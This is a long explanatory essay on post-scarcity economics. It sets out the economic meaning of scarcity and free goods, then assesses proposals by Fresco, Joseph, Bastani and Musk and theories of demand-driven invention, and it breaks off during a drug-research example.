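# Post-scarcity and the economic theory of how scarcity is overcome

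## What scarcity means, and when a good becomes free

Post-scarcity is a hypothetical economy in which machines produce most goods in such quantity, and with so little human work, that people can have them very cheaply or for free. In notebooks from the late 1850s, Karl Marx looked forward to machinery that would cut necessary labour to a minimum and leave people time for art and science. In the twentieth century, the American designer Jacque Fresco, whose Venus Project campaigned for an economy without money, argued that automation would make prices pointless. Elon Musk and other technologists now argue the same about artificial intelligence. Most economists accept that technology lowers costs, often enormously, but deny that lower costs alone end scarcity.

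The disagreement over post-scarcity is partly about facts and partly about the word "scarcity", which has a technical meaning in economics that differs from its everyday one. Using the technical meaning consistently resolves much of the disagreement, or at least changes what it is about.

### Scarcity

Scarcity means that having more of one wanted thing requires giving up some of another. The opportunity cost of using a resource in one way is the most valuable alternative given up. If a field could grow wheat, grow barley or hold a house, the opportunity cost of growing wheat is the barley or the house, whichever is worth more.

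The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, defined economics as the study of how people behave when they have ends to pursue and only scarce means, with alternative uses, to pursue them with. Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins’s Essay on the Nature and Significance*, says this is still the most widely used definition of the field. Under this definition, people have to choose only when their aims compete for limited means that could serve either. Someone who wants two things and has ample time and means for both has no economic problem. A limited supply does not create one on its own either. Robbins remarks that the manna that fell from heaven in the Bible may have been in short supply, but if nobody could trade it or save it for later, there was nothing to decide.

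Scarcity is thus a relation between things and wants, and has little to do with rarity. Good eggs are scarce because there are not enough to go round, while bad eggs, though far fewer, are not scarce because nobody wants them. Robbins's best example comes from Winston Churchill, who was running Britain's Ministry of Munitions when the Armistice took effect at 11 a.m. on 11 November 1918. The country's guns, explosives and lathes were wealth at 10.55 and had become a burden by 11.05. They were physically the same, but the purposes people had for them had changed. Scarcity can therefore shrink through more goods or fewer wants, and Robbins allowed that creatures might exist with aims so modest that every good would be free to them.

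### Prices, shortages and poverty

The price of a good is what a buyer pays for one unit. Demand is the amount that buyers are willing and able to buy at each price, and supply is the amount that producers will offer at each price. As the price rises, buyers usually want less and producers usually offer more. Saylor Academy's *Demand, Supply, and Equilibrium in Markets for Goods and Services* gives the example of petrol, where a higher price leads oil firms to drill more wells and filling stations to stay open longer.

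A shortage occurs when buyers want more than sellers offer at the current price. *A comment on scarcity*, by the economist M. Northrup Buechner (2014), gives the example of a lumber industry that sells two million board feet a day at 17 cents a foot. Customers come to want three million, but the mills cannot cut any more, so traders bid the price up to 23 cents, at which customers again want two million. The higher price ends the shortage, but lumber is still scarce because a board used in one person's roof cannot be used in another person's fence. A price change can remove a shortage within a day, and a badly set price can create one even in a rich country with full warehouses.

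Higher Rock Education, a teaching site, warns students not to confuse scarcity with poverty, since even the richest people and companies face limits, such as the number of hours in a day. Confusing the two can also hide poverty, because economists count only effective demand, which is desire backed by the means to pay. Penn State's *Supply and Demand* points out that a homeless person probably has no effective demand for shelter. A city can therefore have empty flats and people sleeping in doorways without a housing shortage in the economist's sense, and well-stocked shops are weak evidence that everyone has enough.

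Four more terms concern producers. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, as opposed to the average cost of all units. A capital good is a product, such as a tool, factory or robot, that people use to make other goods. An entrepreneur is someone who commits resources to a use, hoping that buyers will pay more than those resources cost. Profit, to economists, is the revenue left after subtracting the market cost of all inputs, including the owner's own capital and time. Accountants don't subtract the owner's capital and time, so their profit figure is larger. A baker who takes in 100,000 a year and pays out 70,000 for flour, rent and wages has an accounting profit of 30,000. If the baker could earn 25,000 working for someone else and 5,000 by investing the money tied up in the ovens, the economic profit is zero.

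### When a good is free

In 1871, sixty years before Robbins, the Austrian economist Carl Menger divided goods in *Principles of Economics* by comparing how much people require with how much is available. When people require more of a good than is available, they economise. They guard each unit, keep it from spoiling, choose which needs to meet and try to get the most from what they have. Menger called such goods economic goods. When more of a good is available than people require, they stop economising.

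Menger gives the example of a village beside a mountain stream. The villagers need 200 pails of water a day, or 300 at most, and the stream carries 200,000 on a normal day and 100,000 in the worst drought. They have no reason to economise, so nobody saves water, ranks its uses or claims a share of it. Menger, who was not a socialist, wrote that "men are communists whenever possible under existing natural conditions." In his account, property arises for the same reason as economising. When there is not enough for everyone, some people's requirements go unmet, and society has to protect those who hold the goods from those who lack them. Reformers can redistribute property, but they could abolish it only by supplying enough of every economic good to meet everyone's requirements, or by reducing requirements until the existing supply was enough.

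A good's physical properties don't determine whether it is free or economic. Timber, for example, is free in a virgin forest but costly in a town. Menger also thought that free goods tend to become economic ones as civilisation advances, because population and needs grow and people learn new uses for things. By his time, firewood had gone through this change in most of Germany. Radio frequencies are a later example, in which new technology created the scarcity, since they were worthless until somebody could transmit on them.

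By Menger's comparison, a good is free only if the amount available without giving anything up is at least what people would take at a price of zero. The stream water meets this test because even a drought leaves 100,000 pails a day and the village needs only 300. The economist Ian Steedman (1989) states the condition formally as supply being not less than demand at a zero price, where "price" means social opportunity cost rather than the price in a shop. He adds that supply and demand for each good depend on the prices of all the others, so nobody can tell whether one good is free by looking at that good alone. This complicates any forecast of abundance. If cheap machinery brought a paper mill to Menger's village, and the mill needed 150,000 pails a day, water would be scarce in a drought even if the stream carried as much as in earlier droughts.

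### A worked example

Take a good for which the quantity people buy, Q, depends on its price, P, as follows:

$$Q = 100 - 10P$$

Suppose people would take 100 units of a good, and no more, if its price were zero. Each unit costs 4 to make, and competition holds the price at that marginal cost. At that price, buyers take 60 units. If a new machine cuts the marginal cost to 0.4, the price falls to 0.4 and buyers take 96 units.

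That is a tenfold fall in cost, and people now buy 96 per cent of what they would take if the good cost nothing. It is still not a free good, because each unit uses labour, material or machine time that would be worth 0.4 elsewhere. People would take 100 units at no cost, but none can be had without giving something up. If the cost fell further, to 0.04, people would buy 99.6 units, and the good would still not be free.

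The loss from treating the good as free does change. If a government gave the good away and paid the producers out of taxes, people would take all 100 units, including some they value at less than the cost of making them.

| Marginal cost | Units people buy at that price | Extra units they take if the price is zero | Cost of making the extra units | Value of the extra units to those who take them | Net loss |
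|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Value here means what people would have been willing to pay. Among the extra takers, this ranges from just under the marginal cost down to nothing, so it averages half the marginal cost. With this demand curve, the net loss is five times the square of the marginal cost, so cutting the cost by a factor of ten cuts the waste from giving the good away by a factor of a hundred. This favours the technologists, because charging for a good may take more trouble than it saves long before the good becomes free in the strict sense. The calculation assumes that willingness to pay is a fair measure of value, which is doubtful when some would-be buyers are poor, and that 100 units is a fixed ceiling on what people want.

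A price of zero does not make a good free. Menger's examples were the public schools and drinking fountains in the cities of his day. He wrote that schooling and clean water had lost their economic character "for the consumers". The teachers' time and the masons' work on the aqueducts still had other uses, and somebody paid for them. An abundant good can also have a price. Menger reports that peasants in the Carpathians had to buy timber from large landholders who let thousands of logs rot each year because they had no use for them. The wood had a price because the owners could keep people out of the forest. CORE Econ's *Glossary*, which accompanies a widely used textbook, uses the modern term "artificially scarce" for a related case, in which supplying one more user would cost nothing but some people still cannot get the good, as with a film behind a paywall.

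Buechner objects that economists rest their science on scarcity but rarely define it, and that Robbins "never explained or analyzed or defined it". He is mistaken about Robbins, whose *Essay* opens its third chapter with a section headed "The Meaning of Scarcity" that defines it as limitation in relation to demand. Buechner's criticism of the zero-price test is stronger. The test, common in textbooks, is to imagine the price of a good cut to zero and to call the good scarce if people would then want more than there is. Buechner replies that nobody would produce anything at a price of zero, and that the imagined gap is a shortage rather than scarcity. Both criticisms apply to the textbook wording but not to Steedman's version, which imposes no price on anybody and compares what people would take with what is there at no sacrifice.

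Buechner is also right that a yes-or-no test classes both cars and candy bars as scarce. Saying how scarce a good is requires comparing prices, as he does when he estimates that cars are twenty to thirty times as scarce as dishwashers. He also claims that salt is not scarce because anyone who runs out can buy more, but this looks like a disagreement about how to use the word. Someone who buys salt gives up money that would have bought something else, and scarcity here means only that getting the good requires some such sacrifice, however small.

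### Two meanings of post-scarcity

Strict post-scarcity means that every good is a free good. Practical post-scarcity is a much weaker condition, in which everyone can have essentials and most ordinary goods at little or no personal cost, though other things stay scarce. Menger's fountains, built with nineteenth-century engineering and a municipal budget, gave townspeople practical post-scarcity in drinking water, but the stone and labour used to build them remained as scarce as before.

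People on opposite sides of the debate often mean different things by "post-scarcity". Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who works on the effects of advanced AI, calls the term a misnomer. Economists call a resource scarce whenever its price is above zero, and he argues that resources will still have prices however much AI produces, so "material abundance" would be a better phrase. (The Carpathian timber is an exception to that rule of thumb, but it doesn't weaken his argument.) His objection is sound against the strict claim that nothing will be scarce, but not against the practical claim that the economy will be much richer, and he accepts that use of the word. Most writers on post-scarcity do mean something like that, and many say outright that some goods will stay scarce. The saying "there is no such thing as a free lunch", which Econlib presents as a summary of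 opportunity cost, doesn't refute the practical claim either, because an economy can provide plenty for everyone and still have opportunity costs.

Advocates make the reverse mistake. They point to falling costs, which are evidence for practical post-scarcity, and conclude that money and prices will become pointless. That conclusion requires either strict post-scarcity or a separate argument that people can share out scarce goods well without prices.

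The practical definition also has a weakness in the phrase "most ordinary goods". Korinek suggests imagining someone in 1800 predicting that people would be twenty times richer in two centuries. Listeners would have found this inconceivable, and by their standards people in rich countries today almost live in a post-scarcity economy. Few people in these countries feel that they do, because they judge their incomes against present prices and habits. A claim to have reached practical post-scarcity therefore means little until someone specifies which goods it covers.

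However people draw up that list, they still need to explain how costly goods become cheap, and economists have offered rival explanations. Some say that goods come into being because people want them. Others credit entrepreneurs, who seek to profit from the gap between what resources cost and what buyers will pay. Still others credit the slow accumulation of capital goods, which lets each hour of work yield more. Technologists make a more sweeping claim, that technology is enough and abundance will follow once machines can do the work.

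## The case that automation can end scarcity without money

Jacque Fresco, a New Yorker born in 1916, taught himself industrial design and spent decades drawing and modelling cities that machines would build and run. He and his partner, Roxanne Meadows, worked from a 22-acre research centre in Venus, Florida, which gave the Venus Project its name. In a University of Central Lancashire thesis, Yates describes the project as a social movement against "unnecessary suffering", meaning suffering that people could already prevent by using technology properly.

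### Fresco's resource-based economy

Fresco saw most social problems as design faults. In *Designing the Future*, Fresco (2007) compares cars with lifts. Car accidents killed about 43,200 people in the United States in 2005, while lifts carry millions of people a day without colliding because engineers designed them not to. He saw hunger and poverty as design faults too. He argued that technology can already produce enough for everyone, but that people still organise society around scarcity and money, using centuries-old ideas.

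His alternative was a resource-based economy. The Venus Project defines this as a system in which all the planet's resources are the common heritage of its inhabitants, and everyone can have goods and services without money, credit, barter or debt. The first step would be an experimental city. Its researchers would survey the world's farmland, factories, transport, technical staff and population, and keep the results in a constantly updated computer model. Planners would use the model to match production to people's needs and to what the Earth can sustain. For example, they would decide how many hospitals and schools an area got from the make-up of its population. Automated plants would supply the goods, and researchers would develop new materials to overcome shortages.

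Fresco also had a theory of how the money economy would end. In his account, competition forces firms to automate, and the workers they replace, eventually including doctors and engineers, lose their wages. The firms then run out of customers, and the economy collapses. He thought people might look for an alternative only after this happened, since no government had ever planned its own replacement. This theory treats wages as almost the only source of spending, but the owners of machines also spend, and governments can tax them and pay everyone else.

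Fresco died in 2017, aged 101, and nobody has built the experimental city. A group that now republishes the Venus Project's answers to 108 common questions refers to the original organisation as one that "existed prior to 2018", and says it is developing Fresco's proposals further. The rest of the plan depends on the planetary survey, which remains an idea, so his system has no track record.

### If all the money disappeared

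Fresco's best-known argument is a thought experiment in which all the world's money vanishes overnight but the topsoil, factories and skilled people remain. People could still build whatever they needed, so he concluded that they need access to resources and that money only stands in the way. He supported this with two episodes from American history. During the Depression, vacuum cleaners sat in shop windows and cars in showrooms because nobody had the money to buy them. At the start of the Second World War, the country had about 600 first-class fighting aircraft. Fresco says it had the materials and technicians to build more, but not enough money or gold to pay for them, yet it was soon building more than 90,000 planes a year.

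The production figure is right for the peak year, 1944, when American factories built about 96,000 military aircraft. Many economists would also accept the main point. John Maynard Keynes, who advised the British Treasury during the war, told BBC listeners in 1942 that "anything we can actually do we can afford." A government that issues its own currency can always find the money, but it may run short of aluminium or engineers. In the Depression, lack of money really was the obstacle. About a quarter of American workers had no job, and society could have built an extra car while giving up very little, because the people and machines needed to make it were idle.

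By 1942 the idle capacity was running out, and more planes meant less of something else. The United States stopped making civilian cars that February, and the car firms turned their plants over to engines, tanks and bombers. The government rationed petrol, tyres, sugar and meat. The country had enough resources for the planes, but not for both the planes and the cars, which is scarcity in the economist's sense. The war economy also still used money. The government paid the aircraft firms, the firms paid their workers, and the government used taxes and war bonds to take back some of what the workers would otherwise have spent. The episode is good evidence that finance need not limit production, but it offers little evidence that an economy can run without money. War also makes planning easier, because one aim takes priority over most others and generals can say how many bombers they want.

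The thought experiment leaves out a similar problem. If money vanished, the steel mill would still stand, but its managers would have to decide whether the steel should go into bridges, tractors or surgical instruments. Germany came fairly close to this situation after 1945. Its currency was nearly worthless, people bartered or paid in cigarettes, and firms withheld goods from sale. In June 1948 the western zones introduced a new currency and lifted many price controls, and goods appeared in the shops within days, although the factories were the same as before. Economists disagree about how much of the recovery to credit to the new money and how much to the freed prices.

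Fresco could fairly reply that Germany had no computerised plan to replace money. But that reply makes the plan the important part of his proposal, and the survival of the factories doesn't show whether the plan would work.

### Needs, sharing and spare capacity

The filmmaker Peter Joseph founded the Zeitgeist Movement in 2008 and campaigned for Fresco's ideas, though the movement and Fresco's organisation split in 2011. Joseph tried to quantify the case in *Economic Calculation in a Natural Law/Resource-Based Economy (NLRBE)*, a lecture he gave in Berlin on 13 November 2013. ALB, a sympathetic listener, noted on a socialist forum, in *Peter Joseph in Berlin*, that only the last 35 minutes of the 105-minute talk dealt with how to organise production without money.

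Joseph calls the term "post-scarcity" a little misleading. He accepts that something will always be scarce, because endless abundance of everything is impossible on a finite planet. He agrees with an economist who told one of his colleagues that not everyone can have a fancy steak or a Ferrari, but he doesn't think it matters. He says that needs come from human evolution, while wants come from culture and change with it, and that people who cannot meet their needs suffer illness and disorder at rates that statisticians can predict. He objects that markets treat needs and wants alike, and he is right that a dollar spent on a yacht counts for as much in a market as a dollar spent on insulin.

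Joseph's goal is therefore practical post-scarcity, with needs first. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but people would still have to choose between needs. A nurse who is giving vaccinations, for example, cannot deliver a baby at the same time. Joseph also promises everyone a high standard of living "based on current cultural preferences", which would mean meeting many wants as well as needs.

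Sharing is meant to make the goal easier to reach. People buy things they seldom use, and Joseph, a filmmaker, says he buys equipment he could rent because he can resell it later. He proposes libraries where people would borrow goods and return them for reuse or recycling. If 100 people each need a camera on five days a year, two cameras can cover all 500 camera-days, provided the days are spread evenly through the year. If all 100 people want one for the same summer weekend, they need 100 cameras or a rule for deciding who goes without. Sharing therefore works better for goods that people want at different times, such as drills, than for goods they want at once, such as beach houses in August.

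Joseph then estimates what it would take to supply everyone in the world, 7.2 billion people at the time, using only methods already in industrial use. For each good, he takes one real or proposed plant and scales its figures up to the world's population.

| Good | Model plant | Plants needed for the world | Space needed, by Joseph's reckoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 30-storey vertical farm on one city block, feeding 50,000 people | 144,000 | Less than 0.01% of existing farmland |
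| Fresh water | Australian desalination plant producing 150 million cubic metres a year | 60,000 | About 8.5% of the world's coastline |
| Energy | 1,000-megawatt geothermal station | 17,000 | The space taken up by 1,940 coal plants |

He makes similar estimates for wind and solar power, and calculates that solar fields covering about 4 per cent of the world's deserts could match all current energy use. He also calculates that vertical farms standing side by side on all current cropland could feed 34.4 trillion people. The Zeitgeist Movement (2014) repeats these estimates with footnotes. It admits that they leave out many practical factors, but suggests that the margin is large enough to make practical objections moot.

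### Checking the estimates

Joseph puts the world's annual use of fresh water at about 10 trillion cubic metres. A modern plant uses about 3 kilowatt-hours of electricity to desalinate one cubic metre of seawater, so desalinating the whole amount would take:

$$10 \times 10^{12}\ \text{m}^3 \times 3\ \text{kWh/m}^3 = 30 \times 10^{12}\ \text{kWh} = 30{,}000\ \text{TWh}$$

The world generated about 31,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. Desalination on this scale would use nearly all of it, leaving almost nothing for lighting, factories or the vertical farms. Better engineering could reduce the energy needed, but not below the physical minimum of roughly 1 kilowatt-hour per cubic metre for a plant that turns half its seawater into fresh water. The world would also need about 400 times the desalination capacity that the Zeitgeist Movement reports for 2011.

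Joseph himself says that nobody would need to desalinate all the world's water, and his total for water use is also too high. It comes from a "water footprint" of 1,385 cubic metres per person, which includes rain that crops take up from the soil. People draw about 4 trillion cubic metres a year from rivers, lakes and wells. Desalinating that much would take about 12,000 TWh, or two-fifths of the world's electricity.

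Joseph also offers a more modest plan for the 345 million Africans who he says lack fresh water. He would give each of them the full 1,385 cubic metres a year, half of it desalinated seawater. The desalination would need about 700 TWh a year, while all of Africa generates roughly 900. But this again includes water for farming and industry. A household can live decently on about 100 litres per person per day, and supplying that to 345 million people entirely from seawater would take about 38 TWh a year, just over 0.1 per cent of the world's electricity. Pipes and pumps would add to the cost, but Joseph is right that no physical limit forces anyone to go without clean drinking water. His argument is weaker when he extends it to all the water that farms and industry use.

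The food estimate is much weaker. Joseph notes that the world already produces about 2,720 kilocalories per person per day, or a steady 132 watts. At that rate, food for 50,000 people supplies 6.6 megawatts. Even in a sunny place, sunlight on a 6.4-acre city block averages only about 5 megawatts over the day and the year, so the farm's crops would have to contain more energy than the sun delivers to the site. A lone tower can catch extra light on its sides, but towers side by side cannot, so the figure of 34.4 trillion people is impossible without lamps.

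If plants turned 3 per cent of the lamps' electricity into food energy, which is generous, each farm would need about 220 megawatts. All 144,000 farms would use about 280,000 TWh a year, nine times the electricity the world now generates. Because lamps use so much electricity, most vertical farms grow lettuce and herbs, which contain few calories and sell at high prices.

The main weakness of the method is that Joseph measures each good mainly by the space it takes up, which is the input that vertical farms and desalination plants need least. He also treats each good separately, which Steedman warned against. His 17,000 geothermal stations would cover the energy that people use now, about 153,000 TWh a year, but would leave nothing for his farms and desalination plants. Including both would roughly triple the energy needed and raise the number of stations to about 53,000. The world's geothermal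 plants today have a combined capacity equal to about 16 of his 1,000-megawatt stations.

The larger total is still physically possible. By Joseph's solar figures, it would take about an eighth of the world's deserts, and solar panels have become much cheaper since he spoke. His estimates show that the Earth has enough sunlight, heat and seawater to support everyone at a high standard of living, but they omit what people would have to give up to use them. The steel, copper, drilling crews and construction workers all have other uses, and planners who need all of them at once must rank those uses. Joseph proposes an index that would score each material by its scarcity, but the economist Robert Murphy has replied that this cannot replace prices.

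One of his figures even counts against the view that technology is the main obstacle to ending scarcity. He says about one person in eight was undernourished when the world already produced enough food for everyone. He blames the market. Whether or not he is right about that, a lack of farming technology did not cause their hunger.

### Bastani and falling costs

Aaron Bastani, a British journalist and co-founder of the left-wing outlet Novara Media, bases his case on costs rather than capacity. In his 2019 manifesto, *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, he draws on Marx's notebooks on machinery and argues that several technologies, including solar power, gene editing, cultured meat and asteroid mining, are leading to what he calls "extreme supply".

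Bastani takes the digital file as his model. The first copy of a film may cost millions to make, but the next copy costs almost nothing. If competition pushed the price down to the marginal cost, the maker could never recover the cost of the first copy, so firms rely on copyright or monopoly to exclude people who don't pay. Bastani expects this problem to spread from information to energy, food and materials, with firms keeping those goods artificially scarce too. He wants the state to provide housing, transport, education, health care and information free of charge. People would still use money, which Fresco would abolish all at once, but they would need it for fewer things.

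The comparison with files is the weak part of the argument, because a second solar panel takes as much glass, silicon and land as the first, however cheap panels become. The technologies have also progressed at very different speeds. Solar power has kept getting cheaper, but NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission, which cost more than a billion dollars, brought back about 120 grams of asteroid material in 2023.

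Bastani's policy doesn't depend on the comparison, though. As the worked example with marginal costs of 4 and 0.4 showed, giving a good away can make sense long before it costs nothing to produce. So one can argue for free buses or broadband by comparing their costs and benefits, without forecasting extreme supply.

### Musk and the fading of money

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, now makes the best-known version of the argument. In June 2026, around the time SpaceX's flotation made him the world's first trillionaire, he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that money would stop being relevant (Rogelberg 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status*). The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports his July forecast that within ten years robots will help bring such "amazing abundance" that money becomes meaningless.

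At the White House on 29 September, he called an "age of abundance" the most likely long-term outcome. He said everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone in the room, himself included.

In *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Musk's argument that people want money to buy goods and services, so money has no purpose once AI and robots produce more of both than anyone could consume. Musk has also described wages as "a database for labor allocation", which AI and robots would make unnecessary.

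The case for doing without money involves two separate arguments, because money both directs people into work and rations what they produce. If machines did all the work, wages would no longer be needed to give people a reason to work. Rationing would still be needed for as long as people wanted more than the machines could make, and somebody would still have to decide what each machine should do next.

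Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*, quotes Elon Musk as saying "if you want a castle, robots will build you a castle." Musk expects a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade. Shared equally among some eight billion people, a billion robots working round the clock would give each person about three robot-hours a day. If a castle took a million robot-hours, building it with one person's share would take about 900 years.

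Musk would reply that robots can build more robots, and he expects their number to grow exponentially. If the number of robots doubled ten times, the wait would fall to about eleven months. The strongest point in his favour is that such growth could make robot labour extremely cheap. But the castle would still need stone, energy and a hill, and the supply of hills would not grow with the number of robots.

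Musk tends to conflate two forecasts. The first is that a "universal high income" will let everyone afford a great deal, and the second is that money will not matter at all. A universal high income would be a form of practical post-scarcity and is compatible with prices, since people would spend that income on goods. Cheaper goods are evidence for the first forecast, but not for the end of money.

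Critics have mocked him for launching a payment service, X Money, days after his July prediction. He introduced it with the words "This is money", which Fortune (2026) called ironic. But the launch doesn't contradict his prediction, since people will have to pay for things until 2036 even if he is right. His pay package from Tesla, worth up to a trillion dollars, doesn't prove that he doubts his forecast either, because it consists of shares, which carry control over the company. If money lost its importance, control over the factories that build the robots might matter more than ever.

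Musk's record is a better reason for caution. As Fore notes, he has made similar predictions for years and has kept pushing back the date. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an ‘age of abundance’ for everyone*, says the prediction depends on much more capable AI, cheap and reliable humanoid robots, a huge expansion of automated manufacturing, and plentiful energy and computing power. AI is advancing very quickly, but the robots are further behind, and Tesla has had trouble developing and mass-producing its own, Optimus.

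The date matters to anyone who acts on the forecast. *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* (Pavithran, 2026) reported that by late October Musk was suggesting that AI could make saving money pointless. People who stop saving may be poor in old age if he is wrong, which is worse than having given up a few holidays to save if he proves right in 2036.

Fresco and Musk describe similar machines but expect money to end in different ways. Fresco wanted people to abolish it once they had placed the world's resources under common ownership and built a system to manage them. He therefore had to explain how planners would choose among uses for those resources without prices. Musk expects money to fade as output grows, and his forecast requires no change in who owns the machines. He avoids Fresco's question only if output exceeds everything people want. The investor Vinod Khosla says money will stop mattering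 by 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance."

In Musk's version, people's only remaining role in production would be to "convey [their] wishes to the robot." He advises young people to get as broad an education as they can, covering arts, sciences and engineering, so that they will know what to ask for.

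## The view that desire brings goods into being

Some people think that wanting things is already the most important part of production, even though robots can't yet do the rest. On this view, goods become plentiful when people want them enough, because wants determine what is worth making, spending puts idle workers and machines to use, and inventors work on things that customers will buy. Few economists would state this view so bluntly, but each step has serious theory or evidence behind it.

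### Wants and value

According to a Mises Institute guide to Menger's *Principles*, he held that a good must be able to satisfy a human need, people must know that it can, and it must be available. Menger applied the same reasoning to the things people use to make other things. Flour, ovens and bakers' labour are goods only because people want bread. Menger argued that if everyone lost the taste for tobacco, the leaf in the warehouses, the seed and the specialised tools would stop being goods too, much as Churchill's shells did at the Armistice.

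Value also comes from wants in this theory. Menger argued that a good's value depends on the importance of the satisfactions people would lose without it, not on the labour or materials that went into it. A diamond is worth the same whether someone found it by accident or spent a thousand days digging for it.

This is a strong argument that desire determines what is worth making, but it doesn't explain how much people end up with. In the earlier worked example, buyers' wants never changed, and they bought more only because a better machine had cut the cost.

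### Idle workers and unmet wants

John Maynard Keynes gave spending a larger role in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He argued that a country can fail to produce goods that its people want and that its workers and factories could make. Firms hire only as many workers as they expect sales to pay for. They sell consumer goods to households and capital goods to other firms that are investing. When incomes rise, households spend more but save part of the increase. Investment has to fill the gap that saving leaves in spending, and Keynes saw no reason why it always would.

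Suppose that households spend 100 plus three-quarters of their income. Output, Y, is also everyone's income, and I is investment, so firms sell all they make only when:

$$Y = 100 + 0.75Y + I$$

If an economy can produce 800 at full employment and households would buy 700 of that, firms must invest 100 for all of it to be sold. If firms invest only 50, they cannot sell everything, so they lay people off. Incomes fall, households cut their spending, and output keeps falling until it reaches 600. Nobody wants less than before, and the people and machines that could produce the other 200 are still there. Keynes called this "the paradox of poverty in the midst of plenty".

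He also thought the problem would grow with wealth. If capacity doubled to 1,600 and habits stayed the same, households would buy 1,300 and firms would have to invest 300, three times as much as before for twice the output. This is a difficulty for the view that the ability to produce is enough, and it would matter more if automation took away the wages that people spend.

Keynes used the term "effective demand" for the level of spending at which output settles. It is the economy-wide version of desire backed by the means to pay, and in his theory desire raises output only when it has that backing. The unemployed of the 1930s badly wanted food and coats, but wanting them more would not have reopened factories, because they lacked the money to buy them.

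### Invention and the size of the market

Keynes took technology as given, so his theory does little to explain where better machines come from. The American economist Jacob Schmookler thought that demand mattered more than scientific progress, the usual explanation, and spent years counting patents to test this.

In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, Schmookler (1962) compared railway patents in the United States with railway investment and share prices over about a century. All three rose and fell together. Inflation-adjusted share prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents usually turned one to three years later, whereas they should have turned first if inventions had set off the investment booms. Much of that lag was the time the Patent Office took to grant a patent, so Schmookler concluded that inventing and investing moved at about the same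 time.

Schmookler used a list of about 250 important railway inventions to test whether a few great inventions led the way and ordinary ones followed. Where a turning point was hard to date, he picked the date that favoured this theory. Even so, the turning points in important inventions came before those in investment only six times, after them six times and in the same year twice. Schmookler argued that an improvement to a locomotive pays best when railways are buying locomotives, so inventors push harder then.

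Schmookler's 1966 book, *Invention and Economic Growth*, compared industries. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) reports that, in Schmookler's data, differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in how many capital-goods patents served each industry. But Schmookler covered at most 23 industries, many of them old ones such as lumber and paper. When Scherer repeated the test with patents from 443 large companies and 245 manufacturing industries, the figure fell to 54 per cent. The link with demand was much weaker still for inventions in industrial materials.

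Scherer then looked at the industries where inventions originated. Their sales explained only 24 per cent of the variation in patents. When he also sorted the industries into seven groups by the kind of technology they used, such as electronics or organic chemistry, he could explain 81 per cent. A big market evidently attracts inventors, but they invent much more in fields where the underlying knowledge is rich. Schmookler himself conceded that the inventions that create an industry have to come before the demand for improvements to it, since nobody could want a better locomotive brake before there were locomotives.

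Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a good invention creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, addressed this problem by using a change in market size that new drugs did not cause, the aging of the American baby boomers. As the boomers aged, the market shrank for drugs used mostly by young people and grew for drugs used mostly by middle-aged people. Acemoglu and Linn divided drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the late 1990s to estimate the share of income that each age group spent on each category. They held those shares fixed and let only the total income of each age group change, which gave them a "potential market" for each category in every five-year period from 1970 to 2000. They then compared this with the number of new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration had approved.

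| Type of drug | Rise in approvals when the potential market grows by 1% |
|---|---|
| All new drugs, including generic copies | 6% |
| Non-generic drugs | About 4% |
| Drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States | 4–6% |

A 1 per cent rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4 per cent in actual spending, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in line with spending. This makes the large size of these effects more plausible. The results held up when Acemoglu and Linn allowed for advances in biotechnology and other scientific changes.

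This is the best evidence that invention follows demand, but it has two limits. It counts drugs, and the extra drugs may be less useful than the ones companies would have developed anyway. Acemoglu and Linn's method also removes anything that raised or lowered approvals in every category at once, so they can show that research moved from young people's illnesses to middle-aged people's, but not that more demand everywhere would produce more research in total.

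### Say's reply

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, in *A Treatise on Political Economy* (1803), had already attacked the idea that demand comes first. Manufacturers complained that goods were easy to make but hard to sell. Say answered that "it is production which opens a demand for products", because people pay for products with other products. A farmer can buy a clothier's woollens after a good harvest but not after a failed one, because he pays with the money from his crop. The money only transfers the crop's value to the clothier, who soon spends it in turn.

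This idea is now known as Say's law. Say concluded that a government gains nothing by encouraging people to consume, because "the difficulty lies in supplying the means, not in stimulating the desire of consumption." He noted that the French of his time bought and sold five or six times as many goods as they had under Charles VI, four centuries earlier. It is unlikely that medieval peasants traded so much less because they wanted less.

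Say knew that goods sometimes pile up unsold. He explained that producers have made too much of one thing or too little of others. When a critic pointed to the English manufactures flooding Brazil, Say replied that Brazil was producing too little to pay for them.

The weak point in Say's argument is his claim that sellers are as anxious to get rid of money as goods. If they save the money and no firm borrows it to invest, total spending can fall short of total output. Keynes read Say's law as the claim that this never happens. For that to hold in the example above, investment would have to rise to 100 by itself whenever the economy could produce 800, which is hard to reconcile with the Depression. But Keynes's objection concerns how much of its existing capacity a country uses. Say is much more convincing on why one country has far more capacity than another, which matters more for post-scarcity.

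### Need without money

Say's point applies to individuals too. A person who has nothing to sell can want a thing desperately and have no effect on the market for it. Medicine shows this best, because Acemoglu and Linn measured market size by patients' incomes as well as their numbers. In their model, the number of new drugs per year for disease j is:

$$n_j = \max(\delta_j \pi_j - r,\ 0)$$

Here δ is the number of new drugs expected from each dollar of research, π is the yearly profit on the best existing drug and r is the interest rate. The profit is proportional to the patients' total income. Suppose that a billion dollars of research yields one new drug on average, the best drug earns $100 million a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The formula gives 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 new drugs a year, or one every twenty years. If there were just as many patients and they were just as ill, but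 they had a tenth of the income, the profit would be $10 million. Nobody would do any research, because 0.01 is less than 0.05.

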